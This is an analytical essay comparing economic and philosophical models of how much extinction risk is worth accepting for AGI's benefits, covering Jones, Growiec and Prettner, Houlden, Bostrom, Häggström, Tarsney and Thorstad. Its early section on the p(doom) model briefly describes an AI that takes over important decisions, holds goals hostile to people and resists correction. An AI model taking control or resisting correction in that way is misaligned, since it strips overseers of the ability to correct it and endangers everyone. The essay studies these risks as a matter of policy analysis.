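Jones has the disaster strike when AI arrives. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also consider AI that serves people well for decades and then kills them. They write about transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, a slightly higher bar than AGI. In their model it arrives with probability p₁ and takes over the important decisions with probability p₂. Its goals then conflict with human flourishing from the start with probability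 p₃. If they don't, there is still a probability p₄ that the AI isn't "corrigible", meaning that it won't correct its goals when circumstances change. The chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment is:

> p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If the chances that AI arrives, takes over, has bad goals and resists correction are each 50%, the total risk is 19% and the chance of a takeover that turns out well is 6%. If AI is certain to arrive, with a 30% chance of taking over, a 30% chance of bad goals and a 50% chance of resisting correction, the total risk is about 20%, but the chance of a takeover that turns out well is 10.5%. Two people can therefore agree on the risk and still disagree about whether the gamble is worthwhile.

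Growiec and Prettner describe several ways things could go wrong after an AI takeover. The AI might not care about people at all. It might pursue a goal that leaves out something they need, such as fresh water, or includes something that kills them. Rapid growth might poison the environment or wear people down psychologically, and the AI might resist changing course. It might also stop working after people have forgotten how to manage without it.

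They also think growth would explode only after a takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. So the planner can't have extreme growth without the danger. They assume 1.75% annual growth without a takeover and try rates from 5% to 40% with one.

In their main case, growth is 30%, the discount rate is 3% and risk aversion is 1.5, which they consider realistic. The planner builds the AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. She would also accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. The two limits are equivalent because, at a 3% discount rate, everything after year 196 makes up only 0.28% of the future's value. If the immediate risk is 0.003% and an AI that resists correction would kill everyone after 50 years, she accepts up to a 1.2% chance of building such an AI.

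If the risk of extinction keeps rising as consumption grows, a planner with risk aversion of 1.5 or 2 refuses to build AGI unless the link between the two is extremely weak. With risk aversion of 2, she refuses even a 0.003% immediate risk of extinction with no later risk. With risk aversion of 0.7 and the same growth and discount rates as in the main case, she builds at any extinction risk below 100%.

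Growiec and Prettner's limit of 0.28% is far below Jones's 4.9%, even though Jones assumes higher risk aversion and slower growth. Most of the gap comes from how they value life. Jones fits his utility curve to the $250,000 that Americans implicitly place on a year of life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at bare subsistence and derive the value of life from the curve. Their published figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which would put subsistence for an American at less than a dollar a year. With risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million at Jones's consumption figure.

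The effect is easy to check by keeping their growth and discount rates and valuing a year of life at six years' consumption, as Jones does.

| Risk aversion | Acceptable risk, as published | Acceptable risk, with Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

With Jones's value of life, the planner in the main case would also accept certain extinction after about 63 years. Neither value comes from choices about extinction, but Jones's comes from what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death. The 0.28% limit is therefore weak evidence that humanity should refuse AI unless it is almost perfectly safe.

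Growiec and Prettner's finding about how much consumption to give up for safety holds up better. Even with logarithmic utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, the figure is still about 80%. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because when consumption grows by 30% a year, losing 87.5% of it puts people only about seven years behind. In a separate 2025 paper, Jones examines how much to spend on safety.

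### Growth without AI, and time to make it safer

In Jones's first model, growth stops when the planner switches the AI off. In the post *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Houlden (2024) lets the economy keep growing at 2% a year without AI and spreads the risk over the years in which the AI runs. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10% growth with AI and a 1% annual risk, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15. It falls because AI now adds eight percentage points of growth instead of ten, and because extinction also destroys the ordinary growth. In some other cases, the planner no longer switches the AI on at all. The 2% baseline matters less when AI brings 30% growth, since it is then small by comparison.

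Houlden also asks whether the planner should wait. He supposes that a six-month pause lowers the annual risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, and that AI then brings 30% growth. In his results, pausing raises the value of the future by 3.27% in the best case and lowers it by around 0.4% in others. Pausing helps only when extra income keeps much of its value and the planner either discounts the future little or gets the larger cut in risk.

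He then lets the planner choose the length of the pause, with the annual risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. She waits 5 years in one case, which lowers the annual risk to 0.6%, and 13 years in another, which lowers it to 0.27%. His original table showed no pause for planners who value extra income less. But in August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, which had returned the best answer among nearby options instead of the best overall. With his corrected code, pausing is optimal in some cases where the table showed no pause.

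A rough calculation supports the correction. With risk aversion of 2 and a discount rate of 2%, a planner who faces 30% growth and a 1% annual risk would run the AI for about two and a half years, at a total risk of about 2.4%. Cutting the annual risk by a tenth saves 0.24% of the value of the future, while delaying the gains by six months loses about 0.05%. That suggests the six-month pause should also benefit the planner, although Houlden's results for that pause, which he didn't correct, show it doing harm.

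All of this assumes that waiting makes AI safer. Houlden warns that a pause alone probably wouldn't do this, and that someone would have to fund safety research in the meantime. Jones agrees that delay may be best while the risk is still falling, but once it stops falling, his original calculation applies.

### Where the numbers come from

Jones calls his values of 1% and 2% for the annual risk "completely made up", so readers can't use his first model to decide how long to run an AI. The second model is more useful because readers can compare its limits on acceptable risk with other estimates of the risk. In the survey of researchers that Jones cites in his 2025 paper on spending, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. A planner with risk aversion of 2 would narrowly refuse a 5% risk if AI brought only faster growth, but would readily accept even a 10% risk if AI also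 halved mortality.

The forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament gave a median extinction risk of 0.38%, which is below every limit in Jones's table but above the 0.28% that Growiec and Prettner's planner tolerates. Such forecasts also include the chance that AGI never arrives, so the risk if it does arrive must be higher.

All these models use a single number for risk aversion to represent how fast extra income loses its value as people get richer, how much people dislike gambling and how willing they are to postpone consumption. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that nobody knows whether the same number also describes humanity's attitude to extinction, and they call the subject "uncharted territory".

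### What counts as losing everything

Setting the utility of death to zero does not affect the result, because only the difference between life and death matters, and the value of life determines that difference. But the bad outcome might not be death. With risk aversion of 2 and 10% growth, the acceptable risk would fall from 4.9% to 2.6% if AI left people alive in conditions as far below death as American life today is above it. It would rise to 8.7% if people instead survived under AI rule with half of today's well-being.

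The models also treat extinction as only a large number of individual deaths. Jones points out that his model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 10% of people. Many people feel that the first is worse, and he accepts that counting it as worse would lower the limits. Growiec and Prettner offer an evolutionary reason for this feeling. A family or a species can recover from individual deaths by having more children, but not from the death of everyone at once, so people may reasonably take risks with their own lives that they wouldn't take with humanity's.

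### Who gains and who gambles

In Jones's model, everyone's income grows at the same rate. If AI instead brought 10% growth to only a tenth of the population and left everyone else at 2%, the acceptable extinction risk would fall from 4.9% to about 0.5% with risk aversion of 2, because everyone would face the danger while only a tenth got the faster growth. Growiec and Prettner also leave inequality out of their calculations, and say that including it would make the planner more cautious.

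Jones also observes that poor people have more reason to accept extinction risk in exchange for growth, since extra income is worth more to them. With logarithmic utility, a year of life for someone who lives on $500 a year is worth only about 1.6 years of their consumption. If AI raised that person's income by 10% a year, they would accept an annual extinction risk of up to about 6%, compared with 1.7% for the average American.

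This is a good bet only if that person receives the income. A farmer in the Democratic Republic of the Congo who bears the risk while the profits go to California gets nothing in exchange. Jones's more cautious curves also stop making sense at low incomes. With risk aversion of 2, utility is negative below a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, which would imply that people who consume less than that are better off dead. That curve may suit an average American, but nobody should use it to value the lives of the poor.

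### The missing planner

Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and company heads to decide whether to develop AGI, since there is no real-world planner to do it. They think these people's careers suggest an unusually high tolerance for existential risk. Competition may also push these leaders to go ahead when they would rather wait.

A company or funder also faces a different choice from the planner, who decides for everyone and so gets either all the growth and all the risk or none of either. If a single project supplied a hundredth of each, the ratio g ÷ δ would be unchanged and Jones's rule would lead to the same decision. But if rivals are going to build the AI anyway, the project's score should count only the growth and risk that come from building it sooner. Forgoing the AI may not be safe either, since in some economists' models stagnation itself prolongs humanity's exposure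 to danger.

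## The case for setting lives risked against lives saved

In Jones's model, longer lives justify far more extinction risk than higher incomes do. Some writers therefore leave income aside and compare only deaths. They include the chance of catastrophe in the score, but they also count the people who will die of other causes while the world waits for AGI. If only people alive today matter, this score can favour building AGI soon, even at a risk that most people would find shocking.

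### The deaths that happen anyway

Between 150,000 and 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease. Sufficiently advanced medicine could in principle prevent nearly all of these deaths. If AGI could do the work of a good biomedical researcher, the world might have hundreds of millions of such researchers instead of tens of thousands, and cures that would otherwise take a century or more might come within decades. Clinical trials, factories and delivery would still take time, so the number of cures wouldn't rise in proportion to the number of researchers.

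Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. A bypass operation might kill the patient, but if it succeeds it brings many more years in better health. Without it, the risk of a fatal heart attack is small on any one day but adds up over the months. The patient might sensibly wait for a more skilful surgeon, though not for long. The comparison to Russian roulette, which critics of AI often prefer, leaves out the danger of waiting, because someone who declines to play is safe. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

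The comparison with surgery is imperfect, since a patient decides only for himself and his children outlive him if the operation fails. People can also accept that some will die because of delay without favoring speed. Someone with grandparents in their nineties may know that fast progress is the grandparents' best hope of living much longer, and still think the danger too great.

### What a year of delay costs

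At 170,000 deaths a day, 62 million people die each year, or about 0.75% of the 8.2 billion now alive. If AGI would end all these deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would lose those 62 million lives, and it would have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points to break even. At 150,000 deaths a day, it would have to cut the risk by 0.67 points.

Whether a year of safety work can achieve this depends on the initial risk. If the work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, waiting a year cuts a 20% risk to 18%. That saves an expected 164 million lives, more than the 62 million lost by waiting. The same year cuts a 5% risk to 4.5%, which saves only 41 million, so waiting does more harm than good. The two balance at an initial risk of about 7%. The median answers in the survey of researchers that Jones cites, 5% and 10%, fall on either side of that level.

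The same arithmetic can score capability work. A project would prevent as many deaths as the $276 million malaria grant, about 67,000, if it brought AGI forward by only nine and a half hours. But the world would also lose nine and a half hours of safety work. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, that loss adds about 177,000 expected deaths, far more than the project prevents. With a 5% risk, it adds about 44,000, so the project saves roughly 20,000 lives on net, still far fewer than the malaria grant.

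If AGI's cures took ten years to reach everyone, a year's delay would still postpone them by a year, and about as many people would die because of it as if the cures had reached everyone at once. The number of years each person gains matters more than how quickly the cures spread. If AGI gave people 20 extra years instead of centuries, those who died during the delay would lose a total of about 1.2 billion years of life. In an extinction, everyone would lose about 60 years, or 492 billion in total, so the break-even would fall to a quarter of a percentage point.

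### Now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age a little over 30, so he gives the average person 40 more years without it. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's annual chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true of any risk below 97%. The general rule also allows for a change in the quality of life:

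> Launch if the risk is below 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the annual chances of dying before and after AGI, and q₀ and q₁ are the corresponding qualities of a year of life. If quality stays the same, the fraction is 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 3%. If AGI cures some diseases but does not slow ageing, so that people have 60 years left instead of 40, the fraction is 40 ÷ 60 and the limit drops to 33%.

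| Years left after a successful launch | Life equally good | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Jones's limit of 50% for AI that doubles lifespans, in his simpler example, follows from the same rule.

The 97% limit, like Jones's limits, would fall if failure could be worse than death. It would be 49% if failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as life today is good. Bostrom also mentions that a superintelligence with bad goals might leave many people alive, in which case a higher chance of building such a system would be tolerable.

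### How long to wait for safer AI

Few people propose never building superintelligence, so the more useful comparison is between launching now and launching later. In Bostrom's timing model, safety work removes a constant share of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying of other causes. Someone who wants to maximise life expectancy should launch once the risk has fallen to:

> Risk at launch = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

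The numerator is the mortality that a successful launch would remove. The rate of safety progress, r, is in the denominator because faster progress makes it worth waiting for a lower risk. (r is a continuous rate, so a 10% annual fall in risk makes r about 0.105.) If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 18.6%, which takes about eight months from 20% and more than nine years from 50%. The delays below are Bostrom's.

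| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits come when risk is high and safety work progresses fairly slowly. If the work achieves almost nothing, people die during the delay for no benefit. A long wait is also unnecessary when the work achieves a great deal, because it is soon finished.

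Most of these waits are probably too short, because Bostrom turns an average of 40 remaining years into a death rate of one in 40 a year. That would be 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. The actual rate is 0.75%, because most people alive today are young enough to live for decades more. Everyone who dies before a successful launch misses the same 1,400 years, whatever their age, so the years of life lost to a short delay depend on how many people die during it. Using the actual death rate in his formula therefore changes the waits substantially.

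| Risk removed each year | Launch once the risk is below (Bostrom's death rate) | The same, at the actual death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 39% |
| 10% | 19% | 6% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best delay is about eleven years instead of eight months, or nearer ten after allowing for the ageing of people now alive. Under the formula, an immediate launch is still best when the risk is low or safety work achieves little, but no longer at many of the risk levels that people who worry about AI have in mind.

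The level of risk at which building soon makes sense depends on how fast safety improves, so no single cut-off can be right for every rate of progress. Advocates of faster development sometimes state a cut-off on the total risk. On one version, building soon is sensible for a person who puts the risk below about 15%, while someone who puts it above about 50% has good reason to want delay. At a 15% risk, launching now maximises life expectancy only if a year of safety work would remove less than about 13% of the risk, using Bostrom's death rate, or less than 4%, using the actual one. At a 50% risk, the figures are 2.3% and 0.6%. Someone who states a cut-off without saying how fast safety improves is therefore assuming that waiting achieves very little.

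An earlier model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021), compares the one-off risk of launching superintelligence with the other dangers to humanity that build up every year. Binder was surprised by how easily a launch risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to accept. He found that selfish people should accept a higher risk, because waiting exposes them to their own chance of dying of cancer or old age, whereas humanity can survive the death of any individual. He therefore worries that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, since a selfish developer might launch a safer system sooner.

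### Discounting, better lives and the worth of extra years

Few people value a year of life centuries from now as much as next year. At Bostrom's 3% discount rate, 1,400 years of life expectancy are worth about 33 years today, and 40 years are worth about 18. Discounting lowers the now-or-never limit from 97% to 44%, so more than half of the original limit depends on giving distant years full weight.

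Discounting also lengthens the best delay, as the table shows for safety progress of 10% a year. Each row after the first adds one assumption to the row above, and all rows use the one-in-40 death rate.

| Assumptions | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
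| Life after AGI is twice as good | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years matter less to those with many | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

A better life after AGI justifies a shorter wait before launching it, but only up to a point, because people would lose that life by dying in a failed launch as well as by dying before a successful one. With a 3% discount rate and progress of 10% a year, someone who expected infinite bliss would still wait if the risk were above 34%. Discounting can also favour an earlier launch once the improvement is large enough, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner.

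The last row of the table accounts for ten more years meaning more to someone with 30 left than to someone with 1,390. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. He bases the adjustment on health economists' estimates of how people value lives of different lengths. At his middle setting, and ignoring discounting, a person with 40 years left would take the coin flip if heads meant at least 102 years.

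Many people would want far more than that. For someone who would insist on 400 years, the undiscounted now-or-never limit is about 66%, compared with 93% at Bostrom's setting. Even with his milder adjustment, the risk at launch stays high. In the last row, it is 18% for a starting risk of 20%, and about 21% for a starting risk of 50% or 80%.

### Why the old and the sick might want AGI sooner

An average hides a conflict between people of different ages. A healthy 20-year-old can wait two decades for safer AI at little personal risk, but an 85-year-old can't. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose if a launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch if they think only of themselves.

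Many philosophers and policy analysts give extra weight to benefits for the worst-off, a view known as prioritarianism. This would probably make the best date earlier than in the tables, though Bostrom doesn't calculate by how much. The younger populations of poor countries don't appear to reverse this, since people in rich countries still have more years left on average, according to evidence he cites.

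The opposite conclusion follows if about 70 years make a full life, so that dying before then is a misfortune and living far beyond it adds little. The young would then have the strongest claim, and they have the most to lose from an early launch. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and rejects it. He thinks people hold it because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which the medicine he has in mind would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study shows that people who are already old and ill put a high value on staying alive, but it is weaker evidence of how much anyone would value a fifth century.

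### A brief pause once AGI exists

The models so far assume that safety improves at a steady pace. Bostrom thinks it will improve fastest just after developers build AGI, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and safety work removes 5% of the risk each year until then. Once AGI exists, progress jumps to an annual rate of 70% for 0.3 years and then 25% for one year, before it drops back to 5% and eventually 2%. The table shows how long developers should wait before deploying the system widely.

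| Death rate once AGI exists | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| Twice as high | No pause | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| As low as after a successful launch | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 7.4 years |

Many of these answers follow directly from the assumptions. The burst of very fast progress lasts 0.3 years (3.6 months), and the fast progress that follows ends after 1.3 years. The best pause often stops exactly when one of these periods ends. The calculation is good evidence that developers should pause while safety is improving quickly, but it isn't evidence of how long the quick improvement will last.

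The death rate could double if AI just short of AGI led to new bioweapons or a major war. It could also fall without AGI, through better treatments for ageing. In Bostrom's example, people who become confident that medicine will cut age-related decline by 90% within five years might sensibly postpone AGI for 50 years, since most of them would live to see it. But he gives no probability for such a breakthrough, and his main tables assume it won't happen. Anyone who thinks that ordinary medicine, or narrower AI built for biology, has a good chance of slowing ageing should favour a longer delay than those tables give.

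Tests could also help developers decide when to stop waiting. Bostrom models a series of tests in which a system's chance of failing each one equals its current risk, so very dangerous systems fail repeatedly. Such tests can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. In the five-year scenario, developers who start with no idea how dangerous the system is and act on the test results pause for an average of 3.2 years instead of 1.3, and the average risk at launch falls from 20.2% to 17.3%. In some other scenarios, testing shortens the pause because good results let developers launch early. Testing has no value if developers intend to launch regardless of the results.

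If developers could also choose how quickly to reach AGI, the best plan in many of Bostrom's scenarios would be to hurry and then pause, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With a 20% risk and AGI five years away, they would build it immediately if they could, and then hold it back for 1.3 years.

The plan depends on developers stopping. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause needs no regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, so no company could pause alone for 1.3 years without falling behind. A longer pause would need a government order or an agreement between countries, and Bostrom lists many ways those could go wrong. Work might move to less careful developers or to the military. Chips and better algorithms might accumulate and make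 later progress more sudden, or a temporary halt might become permanent. If developers hurry to AGI and then can't pause, they lose years of safety work without getting anything in return.

### Whether 97% could ever be acceptable

In a footnote, Bostrom allows that the risk in his models could represent the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, with the other 3% living for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call the second case monstrous, and the first is arguably worse because it would probably leave nobody to carry on.

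Killing people by lottery is morally different from allowing a technology to develop, and a lottery also leaves the survivors and the dead with very unequal lives. Bostrom uses the 97% figure only to show when a launch would raise life expectancy. His later models include some of what that figure leaves out, such as the declining value of extra years, and he denies that the analysis supports any particular policy on its own. But those models can still favour launching at a risk of around 20%, so the objection applies to them too.

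The 97% figure also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If only one person in ten did, the highest risk that would not lower average life expectancy would be 77%, and if only one in a hundred did, it would be 25%. Bostrom discusses who should want AGI sooner, but mostly leaves aside who would share in its benefits.

### What people want besides a longer life

Most people would give up some of their own years for their children, and Bostrom agrees that a grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake. But he thinks these concerns roughly cancel out, because the young also love their parents and grandparents, who don't have time to wait.

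The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's calculation covers only people already alive. It also ignores a preference that some of those people have, himself included, because they care about generations not yet born. He also doubts that most people want what Bostrom's models maximise. If asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, he expects most people to find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%.

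Even a modest concern for humanity's survival can justify a much longer delay. In the first timing model, the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. If people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to leave humanity safer, they could wait nearly 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%. People who wouldn't give up anything for future generations have no reason to wait longer, but parents and citizens make smaller sacrifices of this kind all the time.

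Bostrom deliberately excludes future generations because he thinks the whole problem is too complex for one paper and it helps to examine one side at a time. In 2003, he argued that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made humanity's survival more likely. Häggström calls the restriction a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown the reckless conclusions others may draw from the paper. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, particularly when policymakers may read it. The restriction is a fair way to study a hard problem, but Bostrom's advice to move quickly and pause briefly applies only for people who accept that restriction.

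Häggström also complains that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, but he would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. The surgery analogy supports him on this point, because a surgeon who is sure that an operation would lengthen a patient's life still has to ask the patient first.

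## The case for counting future generations

Bostrom's timing model covers only people alive today. More than twenty years before publishing it, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom worked out how the score changes if it also includes everyone who might live later. He started with the number of people the universe could support and concluded that safety matters far more than speed. If he is right, the possible loss of future generations outweighs everything else in the score.

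### How large the future could be

Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about ten trillion (10¹³) stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. If each person lived for a century, every second of delay in settling it would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

His larger estimate assumes that computers could run human minds. A star's energy might power 10⁴² operations per second, and he estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁷ or fewer. Each star could then support 10²⁵ minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸.

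These figures seem at first to favour speed. Settling the supercluster one second sooner would add more than 100 million times as many lives as GiveWell expects the $276 million malaria grant to save. "Astronomical waste" originally meant this loss from delay, but the wiki entry *Astronomical waste* explains that writers now often use the phrase for the loss from extinction.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

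Delay loses only a small slice of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the galaxies can support people for a billion years, a year's delay loses one billionth of the total. One percentage point of extinction risk loses a hundredth of it in expectation, so:

> Delay worth one percentage point of risk = 1% × 1 billion years = 10 million years

In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying space colonization by more than 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions. This comparison doesn't depend on how many people could live around each star, since the lives lost to delay and to extinction are both proportional to that number. Someone who thinks his population figures are a trillion times too high should still prefer safety to speed, provided that the future is long.

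When future generations count, a year's delay breaks even if it cuts the risk of extinction by one in a billion, compared with about three-quarters of a percentage point when only people alive today count. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after about 160 years, when the risk is roughly one in 100 million. Bostrom's later model gives eight months for the same case. The 160-year figure assumes that nothing else threatens humanity in the meantime, which is unlikely.

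The argument doesn't favour giving up advanced technology altogether. Bostrom wants to maximise the chance that people eventually settle the galaxies, and a permanent halt that kept them on Earth would lose nearly as much as extinction.

If future lives count as much as present ones, they also outweigh the direct benefits of any single project. Even without computer minds, 10³⁰ people would live in the supercluster over a billion years. An added extinction risk of one in 10²⁴ would then cancel out the benefit of a project that saves 1 million lives. Almost anything a developer does could change the risk by more than that, so the project's score depends almost entirely on whether it raises or lowers the risk. For the same reason, capability work that made humanity even slightly safer would score higher than every health programme.

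### What the argument assumes

To reach this conclusion, Bostrom assumes that future lives would be worth living and that creating such lives is good. He also assumes that a person's welfare counts no less when many others are happy or when that person lives later. He says we can relax some of these assumptions. Someone who values diversity, for example, might care less about each extra person in a crowded galaxy but still find the total loss enormous.

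He also says his conclusion could survive some discounting, but ordinary discount rates are far too high. At 1% a year, a life 10,000 years from now counts for less than one part in 10⁴³ of a life today, and by then nobody could have travelled beyond a small part of the galaxy. If the population stayed on Earth at its present size, then at a 3% rate, counting everyone who will ever live would less than double the harm of extinction compared with counting only people alive today. Utilitarians usually reject discounting lives because suffering is no milder when it happens later.

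Other people object that nobody owes anything to someone who may never exist, because if humanity dies out, there is no unborn person who misses out on life. Under this view, usually called neutrality, extinction is terrible for those who die, but the absence of later generations doesn't make it worse.

Neutrality removes future generations from the calculation however many there might be. It also makes it hard to explain what is wrong with a policy that ruins the climate of 2200. Large decisions like this change who meets whom and when they have children, and therefore who is alive in 2200. A different policy would not have made those people better off, because they would never have been born. A defender can reply that misery is a reason not to create someone, while happiness is no reason to create them. But then even a mostly happy future would count as bad overall if it contained some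 miserable people, and extinction might look like an improvement.

The 2003 paper also considers the person-affecting view. If nobody alive today will live to see the galaxies settled, extinction would take an average of 40 years of life from each person, a loss Bostrom compares with poverty, hunger and disease. If some people might live that long, speed also matters, an idea his 2026 paper develops. A funder who adopts neutrality must still count 8.2 billion deaths, and Jones finds that these alone can justify heavy spending on safety.

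### Whether anyone can predict the far future

In January 2026, Barnett, an advocate of faster AI development, attacked Bostrom's argument on practical grounds in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. He points out that people don't judge housing rules, wars or medical treatments by their effects over a billion years. Even with plenty of data, experts disagree about what a housing policy will do in twenty or thirty years. He would therefore score AI by its effects on people alive now, which are the only effects anyone can predict with some reliability.

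The long-term effects of extinction are easier to predict than those of most events. If humanity dies out this century, there will be no people in the year 10,000. It is harder to predict what happens if humanity survives. Nobody can forecast politics that far ahead, and a later disaster might kill everyone anyway, in which case preventing the earlier one gained much less than it seemed to.

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney builds this problem into a model. Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future mostly determine what we ought to do. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Spending it on public health would produce 10,000 quality-adjusted life years. Spending it on preventing extinction would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by one in 50 trillion. He gets that figure by supposing that all of humanity's labour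 for a thousand years could raise that chance by one percentage point, then crediting the $1 million with the share of that labour it would buy.

Each year after that, something may wipe out the difference the money made. Another catastrophe might destroy humanity, or a different intelligent species might appear and take the place of an extinct humanity. Tarsney gives these events a constant combined probability r, so the chance that the difference lasts t years is e^(−rt). If people settle space at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million living around each star, preventing extinction is the better use of the money when r is below 0.0135% a year. If they stay on Earth, r has to be below 0.0000012%, which he considers extremely demanding.

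But Tarsney chose figures unfavorable to his case. If $1 million bought a one-in-ten-billion improvement, and the future Earth held a hundred times as much value as today's, the Earth-bound limit would rise to about 0.6% a year.

Decisions about AGI can also involve much larger probabilities than a donation does. Suppose that the project which saves 1 million lives adds a one in a million risk of extinction. That is only 8,200 expected deaths among people alive today. But suppose that everyone who would ever live counts equally, the population stays at 8.2 billion and people live for about 80 years. Then the project does more harm than good as long as later dangers have less than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone each year, even if humanity never settles another planet.

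Tarsney finds that uncertainty about his own inputs strengthens the case for preventing extinction, because even a small chance of a vast and lasting civilisation raises the expected value enormously. On some plausible views of the world, though, the result depends on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. He calls willingness to act on such probabilities "Pascalian fanaticism", after Pascal's argument for betting on God. This worry is serious for a funder whose grant changes the odds by one in 50 trillion, but less so for a government deciding when to allow AGI, since the AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament gave a median extinction risk of 3%.

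### Later dangers and smaller populations

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts for the sake of argument that creating happy people is good, but still concludes that longtermists overstate the value of preventing extinction. He starts with an example from Bostrom (2013) in which Earth supports a billion people at a time for a billion years, for a total of 10¹⁶ lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives.

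Thorstad objects that this credits today's generation with getting humanity through all ten million centuries. Even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long requires a risk of no more than about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15% to 20%, and there may be little anyone can do now about risks a thousand centuries away.

Dangers that a project does not address also reduce its value. With ten billion lives per century and a 20% risk of extinction each century, humanity can expect about 40 billion future lives. At a 1% risk it can expect 1 trillion, and at 0.1%, 10 trillion. Without this risk, the same rate would give 50 quadrillion lives over 500 million years.

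Thorstad applies this to a proposed $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. One published estimate put its cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad calculates a cost of $35,000 to $100,000 if the total extinction risk is 20% per century and the programme helps only in this century. The best health programmes cost about $100 per year of life saved. His method gives a much lower cost for reducing AI risk, because the estimated risk is hundreds of times larger. A programme of the same price that removed 1% of a 3% risk from AI would cost about $170 per year of life saved.

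In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that pessimism about extinction weakens the case for preventing it. If AI is one of many severe dangers that will recur for centuries, humanity has less to gain from surviving this one. Longtermists can avoid this problem if humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall sharply and stay low. The development of AGI could be such a period if most of the danger comes during the transition. But, as Tarsney points out, most of the extinction risks that worry people today were unimaginable a century ago, and later technologies may bring new ones.

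Thorstad's remaining objection is that longtermists often estimate future populations from how many people a planet could support, rather than from how many children people will have, as demographers do. He reports that if fertility settles at around 1.66 births per woman, only about 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if no catastrophe causes extinction first.

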